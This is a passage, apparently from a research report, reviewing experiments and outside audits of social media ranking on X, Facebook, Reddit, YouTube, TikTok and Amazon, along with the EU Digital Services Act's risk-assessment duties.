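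### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which allowed Gauthier and colleagues to run an experiment without altering anything on X. They paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning ranking on as well as turning it off.

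| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 |

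All the effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Sample size does not explain the difference, since about three times as many people took part in the test of switching ranking off. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, and the margin of error rules out a liberal shift of more than about 0.03.

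Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. About 17% of posts in ranked feeds were conservative, against 15% in chronological ones. Political activists wrote 27% of ranked posts and 22% of chronological ones, while news organisations wrote 11% of ranked posts and 27% of chronological ones. People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after the user turned ranking off. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could see, using the ranked feed for a time left people's chronological feeds with 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

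This helps explain the null results in Meta's 2020 election studies. It also weakens a common reply to critics of ranking, that anyone who dislikes it can turn it off, because users who do so keep the network of accounts that ranking helped to build.

People's warmth towards each party did not change in either test. Affective polarization may be harder to change in seven weeks than an opinion about a current event. A researcher who had measured only polarization would have concluded that X's ranking had no political effect.

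The main doubt is that people who had already chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways that nobody measured, such as wanting more control. They were also older, better educated and more interested in news, but adjusting for these differences did not change the results. The shifts came mostly from Republicans and independents, and the results apply to X in mid-2023, a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

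### Moving hostile posts down, and up

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried to change only one aspect of the feed, whereas switching between feeds changes many at once. Their browser extension used a language model to check each political post on X for eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence. It treated a post as hostile if it contained at least four of them.

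The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Feeds were ordinary for the first three days and altered for the next seven. For one group, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. For another, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
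|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to them | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Opposite changes to the feed produced opposite results, which is good evidence that the posts caused the shift. The size of the shift is much less certain. The 95% interval for the change in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees in the first group and from −4.79 to −0.17 in the second. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in a survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly.

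*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the version published in *Science*, also reports a change of about two degrees, with no detectable difference between the parties. The researchers compare it to roughly three years of rising polarization in the United States. That comparison is generous, because the national trend has lasted for decades and, as Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, nobody knows whether the experimental effect persists. The participants also had a fair amount of politics in their feeds, and the researchers had asked them to use X every day.

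Unlike Meta's experiments, this one picked out posts by how hostile they were, which may be why it changed people's feelings when the others did not.

### Five alternative rankings

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by Stray and colleagues, lasted much longer and covered Facebook, Reddit and X together. The team held a competition for ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of its own. From September 2024 to February 2025, its extension intercepted the first few dozen posts each time a participant opened a feed, and one of the five methods reordered them.

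| Ranking | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments whose wording shows qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value |
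| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take an unexpected position |
| Add News | Inserts news on topics that match the user's interests, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics |

The first three are forms of bridging-based ranking, which favours items that people on both sides of a divide value. A platform could use its own records to promote a post with 40 likes from each side over one with 100 likes from a single side. An outside team doesn't have these records for every post, so the experiment tests approximations of bridging. Two are based on the post's wording, and the third on a language model's prediction about average party supporters. A platform using real approvals might get better or worse results.

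The second ranking scores each post by

**average of its bridging scores − average of its negative scores**

A thoughtful but insulting post might score 0.7 for bridging and 0.5 for negative qualities, while another post scores 0.5 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging ranks the first post higher. Subtracting the negative score from the bridging score gives 0.2 and 0.4, so the second post then ranks higher.

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, which means a random participant with an altered feed would be less polarized than a random one in the control group about 50.8% of the time. On the 100-point thermometer, the gap between people's feelings for the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the two degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that earlier figure measures only the change in warmth towards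 the other party. Part of the 1.5-degree narrowing came from people cooling towards their own side.

The result is also only just significant, in a study with ten main outcomes. It is more believable because the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, and the earlier experiment on X found something similar. Only two rankings had significant effects individually, "Add News" (−0.044) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (−0.042). The sample was too small to show that these two were better than the rest.

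Average use of each platform changed by less than half a minute a day, falling on Facebook and Reddit but rising on X. Diverse Approval, however, significantly reduced time on X.

Participants rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the fall. Add News did about as well as any ranking on polarization but worst on people's experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, and that these two rankings may have displaced posts from people users had chosen to follow. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking did not significantly worsen experiences, which makes it the best candidate of the five for a firm that has promised both healthier debate and a service people enjoy.

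The team found no significant change in most other outcomes, including wellbeing, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even for people whose feeds were up to 15% added news. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Of about 17,000 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. The team found no sign that more people dropped out under one ranking than another. The sample leaned Democratic (62%), and all participants did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. The extension did not work on phones, so it could have missed more than half of what some participants saw.

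Google's Jigsaw unit makes the classifiers used in the first two rankings and partly funded those rankings, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper. One of the two rankings was among the best performers. But the team had registered its main comparisons in advance, which left less room to choose flattering ones, and Add News, which doesn't use Jigsaw's classifiers, did equally well.

### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

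*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Warwick, found that hiding toxic content made people's mental health worse. For six weeks, the researchers' extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. It used another Jigsaw classifier, which predicts what share of people would call a text rude or disrespectful, and hid any text with a predicted share above a third.

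Among the 664 people in the main analysis, an index of anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Some participants in the control group had random posts hidden instead, and their symptoms did not change, so gaps in the feed were not the cause. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey.

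The researchers think toxic posts are part of people's social contact. Participants with filtered feeds reported 0.34 standard deviations more loneliness, though the team added that question only partway through the study. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. Most of the toxic political posts the extension hid came from the participant's own side. That fits Milli and colleagues' finding that people were content to see attacks on their opponents.

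An effect this large needs to be replicated before a firm acts on it. In Meta's project, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, so hiding some of the posts on three platforms would have to have more than twice that effect, in the opposite direction. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with a far larger sample, found no effect on wellbeing, but it used different questions and moved toxic posts down the feed rather than hiding them. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share three authors and some software, and Jigsaw helped fund both.

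If the finding holds, two common promises can conflict. A firm that removes abuse to keep debate healthy might leave some of its users lonelier, yet consider the change a success if it measured only how much toxicity people saw. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting people decide whether to open them, or treating acquaintances' posts more leniently than those of influencers and institutions. They also stress that online hatred harms people outside the feed, whom a survey of users doesn't reach.

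### What the social aims cost

| Experiment | Change | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off on X | Slightly lower engagement, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down on X | No significant change in the 2024 version |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | −22 seconds a day on Facebook, −12 on Reddit, +19 on X |

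Reordering posts for a social purpose appears to reduce time spent on a platform only slightly. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X in their browsers, with a median of 19 minutes. For people like them, a change of 19 seconds would be about 1% or 2% of their use. Meta's chronological feed, by comparison, cut time on Facebook by about a fifth.

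An experiment can be too small to detect a loss of engagement that a firm would care about. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, participants liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, against 4.96% in the control group. This 16% fall was not statistically significant because the group was small. Adding hostile posts was followed by more likes, but that increase was not significant either. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the published version of the study found that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The safest reading is that hostility brings in some engagement, but this experiment was too small to measure how much.

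In an earlier six-week experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues found that completely hiding toxic content reduced time spent, the number of ads people saw and other kinds of engagement (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). A firm paid by advertisers therefore has a financial reason to leave at least some toxic posts in the feed.

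The extra time on X is harder to explain, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says the team doesn't know the reason. If X's ranking had already maximised time on desktop, an outsider's rearrangement of a few dozen posts should have reduced it. X may have been optimising for something else, such as replies, which the 2023 formula rewarded far more than viewing. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best balance between business and social good. That seems right, although people can use X more without getting more out of it.

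Bluesky, a rival to X, lets outsiders build feeds that its users can choose. In an eight-week experiment there with 2,000 Americans, a feed that held back very frequent posters and toxic posts reduced exposure to toxic content, while people enjoyed the platform as much as before (Northwestern University, 2026). Enjoyment is a different measure from use, and closer to what firms promise.

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had language models reorder recommendations that YouTube had made for 97 people's viewing histories. They measured relevance by how high a list placed a video like the one the person watched next. When told to vary the politics and push down conspiratorial or extreme videos, the models produced lists that were less relevant than those they produced without that instruction,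 but still more relevant than YouTube's own order. No viewer saw these lists, and YouTube may not be aiming at that kind of relevance. Still, how much relevance a firm gives up to keep a promise depends on whether one compares the result with the best ranking the firm could build or the one it already runs.

### Why an extension can't show how creators would adapt

Suppose a platform has 100 million American users and an experiment changes the feeds of 7,000 of them. If a newspaper has a million readers among those users, about 70 will be in the experiment. The other 999,930 still get the ordinary ranking and reward the same posts as before, so the newspaper has no reason to write anything differently. The experiment can therefore measure how people respond to a new selection from today's posts, but not what authors would write if the new ranking applied to everyone.

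That second effect could be the larger one. The political parties that blamed Facebook's 2018 change for their more negative posts described this kind of effect. Stray and colleagues expect adaptation to help in their case, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to be constructive. It might, but people could also learn to satisfy the classifier without being more constructive. The team had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had ranked by it, people would soon have written longer comments.

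The same limit applies to participants' friends, whose feeds have not changed and who go on sharing what their own rankings show them. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarized people shared less polarizing posts, so the effect could compound if everyone's feed changed. They therefore think their estimate is too low. That is a reasonable guess about friends, but it is more doubtful for professional creators, who have more to gain from gaming the ranking.

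A platform could find out how ranking affects what people post by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions and comparing them with others. Outsiders can't do that on Facebook or X, but they can build their own feeds for Bluesky. According to Prosocial Ranking Challenge, several members of the team are building open-source Bluesky feeds under the name GreenEarth. If enough people adopt one of them, Bluesky users will have a reason to tailor their posts to it, and researchers will be able to see what they write.

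## Outside audits that test particular promises

The browser experiments above tested feeds that no platform offers. Outsiders can also leave a platform's ranking as it is and check whether it works as the firm said it would. They have tested the buttons for rejecting recommendations on TikTok and YouTube, YouTube's treatment of partisan viewers, Amazon's assurance about its own brands, and TikTok's protection of teenagers.

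### Two ways to audit a feed

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the system shows them. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes a typical three-phase design. Each puppet starts with a fresh browser profile, so no earlier activity affects it. It then carries out the behaviour under study, in this case visiting 20 news articles of one political type. Finally, it opens YouTube's homepage and records the recommendations.

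Two puppets with identical histories still get somewhat different feeds, so researchers run several for each behaviour and compare them with control puppets that behave differently. Location also affects feeds, so *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its puppets on machines inside the country. It used each puppet only once.

In a data-donation study, real users give researchers records of what they saw or did on a platform, usually through a browser extension. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, built one for YouTube called RegretsReporter, which lets people choose whether to share their data. Donated records reflect real habits, but volunteers may not be typical users, and researchers can't hold their behaviour constant.

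### Buttons for refusing recommendations

TikTok offers a "Not Interested" button for videos that people don't want. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested it on the mobile app, which most users prefer to the website. They also cloned accounts by recording the messages the app sends to TikTok's servers about which videos an account has watched, then resending them from new accounts. In a check, the clones' feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. The researchers could then give several accounts the same viewing history and change only what each did next.

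They first trained accounts to like cooking videos, then had the clones scroll through 200 more videos each, with two clones for each behaviour:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Pressing the button cut cooking videos by 84%, to about the level in a feed with no personalisation. It worked significantly better than skipping in ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting.

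The effect did not always last. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that had been skipping a topic and then began watching it again got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. After skipping, cooking videos returned in all five runs, but betting videos in only two of five. Topics returned less often after accounts had used the button. TikTok could fairly defend showing more cooking videos to a user who resumes watching them, since that user probably wants them, but someone trying to give up betting may watch one video on impulse and not want more.

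The main studies of YouTube's buttons are older, and their results look contradictory. YouTube says that people can manage their recommendations with its feedback tools. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a randomised experiment that tested this claim in 2022. Mozilla's extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four existing signals, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group.

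Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of one that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, they counted the later video as a bad recommendation. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the number of volunteers as 22,722 and reports how many bad recommendations each signal prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
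|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs that Mozilla selected as likely to be similar. Across all recommendations in the control group, only about 2.3% were bad. If the same reductions applied there, "Not interested" would lower the number of bad recommendations per 1,000 from 23 to about 20, and "Don't recommend channel" would lower it to 13.

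*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested the same buttons with sock puppets in August 2022. Each puppet watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic, then repeatedly used one method to get rid of such videos. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average.

The puppets' behaviour probably explains much of the gap between 88% and 11%. They pressed the button whenever the topic appeared on the homepage and watched nothing more about it, whereas Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose and may have gone on watching similar videos. Volunteers in the control group could also use YouTube's own buttons, which would have made the buttons' effect look smaller. The measures differed too, since Liu and colleagues' 88% covers a topic's presence on the homepage, while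 Mozilla looked for videos resembling a rejected one on both the homepage and the sidebar beside each video. Both teams found that the buttons had less effect in the sidebar.

So a determined user could probably clear a topic from the homepage, but ordinary use achieved much less. Many people never try, since 44% of the 300 American users Liu and colleagues surveyed didn't know that "Not interested" existed. In a reply to Mozilla quoted by 9to5Google, YouTube said its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable design choice, but many people would take a button marked "Not interested" to promise more.

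### Separating YouTube's recommendations from viewers' choices

YouTube promised in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, after critics had accused it of leading people towards extremism. Ghasemian and colleagues' June 2026 summary of the evidence says that recent audits have found no extremist "rabbit holes" on YouTube and only very mild ideological narrowing, though researchers still dispute whether its recommendations lean to one side.

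Earlier studies could not easily separate the algorithm's influence from the viewer's. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argued that an automated account with a viewing history (a "sock puppet") was a good compromise between a blank account and a real user, because any drift towards extreme videos must come from the recommendations. But a real person with the same history might have chosen more partisan videos than the puppet ended up watching.

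Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, made that comparison in a study that the journal PNAS published in 2024. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched far-right channels to varying degrees. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The other three picked videos by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top recommendation in the sidebar. The researchers calculated

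**viewer's preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos**

Suppose the person's videos average 0.20 on a scale where higher numbers are more partisan, and the bot's average 0.12. In an ordinary audit, researchers would record only the 0.12 and might blame the algorithm for it. Comparing the two gives a preference of 0.08, meaning the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

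On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a long far-right history.

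This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations pushed the average partisan viewer towards more partisan videos in 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence that YouTube kept its 2019 promise, because the team scored videos by their channel's politics, not by whether they were false or borderline, and had no bots from before 2019 for comparison. The measure of preference also includes any taste people acquired from earlier recommendations, much as X's users kept following accounts they had found through its ranking.

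### Amazon's own brands

In 2019 Amazon told Congress that owning a brand makes no difference to how it ranks that brand's products in search. Whether this is true matters most to the sellers who compete with those brands, and its importance to shoppers is less clear. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) uses an economic model and an experiment that hid Amazon's brands from shoppers. It estimates that removing the brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, by 5.4% in the short run. It also finds that moving the brands down the search results would not make shoppers better off overall, because some people prefer them and benefit from finding them near the top.

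The Markup, a non-profit news organisation, had tested the statement itself in 2021. Its *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021) explains the method. Reporters collected 11,342 popular searches and ran them all on one day in January, from a Washington address and without logging in. They analysed the 3,492 searches whose first page included an Amazon brand or a brand sold only on Amazon.

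| | Share of products | Share of top spots |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |
| Paid listings | 17.3% | 59.7% |

To test whether Amazon's products ranked first because they were better or sold more, the reporters trained a model to predict which of the top two unpaid listings Amazon had placed first. Given only whether each product was an Amazon brand or exclusive, the model was right 70.7% of the time. Adding star ratings, numbers of reviews and the other available facts raised this to only 73.2%. In 28% of the cases where an Amazon product came first, a competitor lower on the page had both better ratings and more reviews.

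Amazon did not dispute the data. "We do not favor our store brand products through search," its spokesperson wrote. She said listings labelled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements", not search results. These listings appeared in the same grid as the search results, and about 84% of the Amazon products in the top spot had that label.

Amazon's distinction accounts for much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. With paid listings excluded, Amazon's products made up 7% of the items and took 48% of the top spots. When searches topped by a labelled placement are also excluded, they took about 13%, still nearly twice their share of items. The remaining difference could reflect sales, price or other factors that the reporters couldn't measure. These figures also cover more products than Amazon's statement does, because they include exclusive products from brands that Amazon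 doesn't own.

Amazon's answer to Congress may therefore have been accurate about its search algorithm but misleading about the page that shoppers see. Only 17% of 1,000 American adults surveyed for The Markup expected the first unpaid result to be one of Amazon's own brands.

Later studies found the same pattern using other methods. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used browser data from real shoppers and found that Amazon's brands ranked above similar products, with a boost 30% to 60% as large as the one paid listings got. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) found that Amazon's private-label products averaged 520 recommendations in sponsored slots and 46 in organic ones, though the sample included only 17 such products. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar allegation in its 2023 lawsuit, according to The Markup's *Amazon Ranks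 Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023).

### Teenage accounts on TikTok

Besides its 2021 pledge about runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, TikTok has rules on what younger users may see. The largest recent audit, by Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared accounts registered as 13, 16, 19 and 40 years old in France, Italy and Sweden. The accounts scrolled every half-second to a second, so they showed no interest in anything. A language model then judged whether a sample of the videos was harmful:

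| Age given | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24.5% | 27.9% | 23.7% |
| 19 | 22.5% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

About a quarter of the content that the 13-year-old accounts received counted as harmful. In Italy and Sweden, they received much less of it than the 19-year-old accounts did, but this was not the case in France. "Harmful" covered 13 categories, and the most common was sexually suggestive content, so these figures don't measure how often the accounts received self-harm videos.

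The figures are also rough. The model's agreement with native speakers was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Saffari and Pierri corrected for the model's errors, the combined rate for the French 40-year-old rose from at most 32% to about 49%.

In a separate test in April 2026, the accounts searched for terms linked to harmful content. Between 35% and 56% of the results were harmful, but the amount of harmful content in the accounts' feeds then returned to earlier levels. These few searches therefore had no lasting effect on the feeds, though they might have if the accounts had lingered on the videos they found.

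Lingering on videos seems to make a large difference to what a feed shows. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), researchers in France ran three accounts registered as 13-year-olds and engaged with videos about mental health. Particle.news' *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint* reports that the feeds turned mostly to mental health within 15 to 20 minutes, and that videos expressing suicidal thoughts reached two of the accounts after about 45 minutes. Within three to four hours, according to Amnesty International, the accounts had received videos that romanticised suicide.

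Campaigners had reported similar results before. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as 13-year-olds in four English-speaking countries. It ran eight accounts, half with "loseweight" in the username (New Statesman, 2022), and paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. CCDH's *Deadly by Design* (2022) reports that suicide content appeared within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within 8. In 2023, Amnesty International found that after five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to its automated accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful. That was roughly ten times as many as were shown to accounts that had signalled no interest in mental health. When its researchers rewatched such videos by hand, videos about mental-health struggles made up more than half of the feed within 3 to 20 minutes.

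These tests suggest that TikTok had not solved the problem by late 2025, nearly four years after its announcement. They don't strictly test the promise about runs, because a feed could be half sad videos and still never show two in a row. But TikTok said it was worried about clusters of such videos, and a feed made up mostly of them is a cluster in the ordinary sense. Amnesty International says that when TikTok was asked in 2025 what it had changed, it listed wellbeing measures that mostly predated Amnesty's 2023 research.

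Other 2025 audits cast doubt on TikTok's age protections. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, reported preliminary results showing minimal differences between the content shown to adult and youth accounts. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) found that 83% of the content in TikTok's mode for under-13s was not directed at children, though most of that content may still be suitable for them.

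### Why bots and people get different results

TikTok told Daily Dot that CCDH's test "does not reflect genuine behavior or viewing experiences of real people". To see how much this matters, it helps to split what users see into two parts:

**average exposure = Σ_b (share of users who behave in way b) × (exposure the system gives to behaviour b)**

Sock-puppet audits measure the exposure that follows from a few chosen behaviours, and data-donation studies measure average exposure among volunteers. Suppose 2% of teenagers linger on every sad video and get feeds that are 50% sad, while the other 98% get feeds that are 5% sad. A sock-puppet audit could correctly report 50%, and a data-donation study could correctly report the average, 5.9%.

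TikTok's objection is fair when someone presents a test account's feed as what teenagers typically see. But it is a weak defence of the promise about clusters, which matters most for the few people whose behaviour brings clusters into their feeds. In this example, 2% of ten million teenagers would be 200,000 people.

Scripted accounts can also give a wrong measure of exposure. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, notes that its accounts were new and had a single interest, whereas real adolescents have several. If a new account watches only sad videos, the system has nothing else to go on, so the feed might change faster than it would for a teenager who has also spent two years watching football. Cloned accounts and bots that replay real histories reduce this problem. Researchers are also starting to use AI agents as test accounts, as in *Using AI Agents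 to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), but they would still have to check that an agent reacts to videos as a teenager would.

Donated data have the opposite weakness, because they show what reached people but not what would have reached them if they had behaved differently. They can also miss rare users, such as the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, who seldom volunteer for studies.

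Neither method reveals the ranking objective, because different objectives can produce the same feed. TikTok's system might fill a feed with sad videos because its formula rewards viewing time, because it wrongly predicts that the viewer will be satisfied, or because a filter for such videos misses most of them. The Markup could not see Amazon's data on clicks, returns or sales, any of which might affect its ranking. JT Meng, a former Amazon brand manager, said in The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own “Brands” First Above Better Rated Products* (2021) that staff used to copy a competitor's search ranking to a new Amazon product for six months or longer. To an outsider, such a product would have looked like any other that ranked well. Meng said that Amazon had stopped allowing the practice by the time he left in 2016.

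Platforms also influence which audits are possible. Many studies of YouTube relied on a data service that let researchers trace its recommendations, but YouTube no longer offers it, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). In Europe, the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data, so their access no longer depends only on what platforms choose to offer.

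## Risk reports and audits required by European law

People who audit a feed from outside have to infer how its ranking works from what it shows them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to explain some of this themselves. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces these duties. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission's list includes services run by Meta, Google, X and TikTok, and in August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox.

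### What the law asks for

| Article | Duty, as it applies to ranking |
|---|---|
| 27 | State the main factors behind recommendations in the terms and conditions, with any options for changing them |
| 34 | Assess "systemic risks" every year, including how the design of the recommender system affects them |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year |
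| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to some researchers |
| 42 | Publish the risk assessment and the audit report |

The systemic risks in Article 34 fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and wellbeing. A platform must also assess these risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

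None of these articles makes a platform publish its ranking objective, its weights or the metrics it uses to approve launches. Article 27 comes closest, because it requires platforms to disclose the criteria that are "most significant" in deciding what people see and the reasons for their relative importance, but a platform can describe both in words rather than numbers. Regulators can demand more under Article 40, including an explanation of how a platform tests its recommender system.

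Article 38 only requires the platform to offer an alternative that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour, so a list of the country's most popular videos would qualify. The platform doesn't have to make the alternative the default, and most people stay with the default.

The published reports are out of date when they appear, because a platform has three months to publish an audit after receiving it. Google's 2025 audits covered a period that ended on 31 May. Google received them from the accounting firm EY on 27 August, and that year's reports became public in late November, six months after the period ended. Ranking systems can change many times in six months, and by late 2026 X was releasing new ranking code about once a week.

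### How TikTok rates its own rabbit holes

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated videos on one theme, which most people would call a rabbit hole. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok concedes in the assessment that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what a person sees, and that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even if every video complies with TikTok's rules.

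Assessments of this kind begin with two judgements, how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Together they give the inherent risk, which is the risk before any protections. The firm then allows for its protections and arrives at the residual risk. TikTok's ratings were:

| Step | Rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Inherent risk | Medium-High |
| Residual risk | Medium |

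TikTok gave these ratings to a whole category, "Online Engagement Risks", which covers Concentrated Content as well as extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok could therefore lower the category's rating by removing more videos of dangerous challenges, even if its feeds became more repetitive. The ratings also cover minors and adults together. A move from Medium-High to Medium could mean that the protections prevented a tenth of the harm or nine-tenths of it.

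ECNL (2026), a legal non-profit, found a similar problem in TikTok's assessment of fundamental rights. TikTok again rated the residual risk as Medium but gave no substantive information about how it reached that rating.

TikTok's main protection against rabbit holes is a set of dispersion models. These are meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on themes that TikTok permits but that may cause problems when people see them repeatedly, such as borderline extreme dieting and "mental health narratives". Like TikTok's 2021 announcement, the assessment doesn't give how many similar videos TikTok allows in a row. According to Isola, it states only that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

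### What TikTok counts

TikTok supported its Medium rating by citing the number of videos it had removed. Between July 2024 and March 2025, after reports from users, it took down 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so, as Isola points out, the removal counts don't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme.

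Suppose three people each see 20 videos, and all the sad ones are within the rules:

| | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad videos | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Where they appear | The first five places | Every fourth place | Every second place |
| Chance that a sad video is followed by another | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Videos removed for breaking rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The removal count is the same for all three feeds. Measuring runs of sad videos would detect the problem in feed A but miss it in feed C, where half the videos are sad. TikTok would need to report both the runs and the overall share of sad videos for its most heavily exposed users. It could show that dispersion works by switching the models off for a small random group of users and comparing the results. Withholding a protection raises an ethical problem, but TikTok could avoid most of it by testing a stronger setting against the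 current one.

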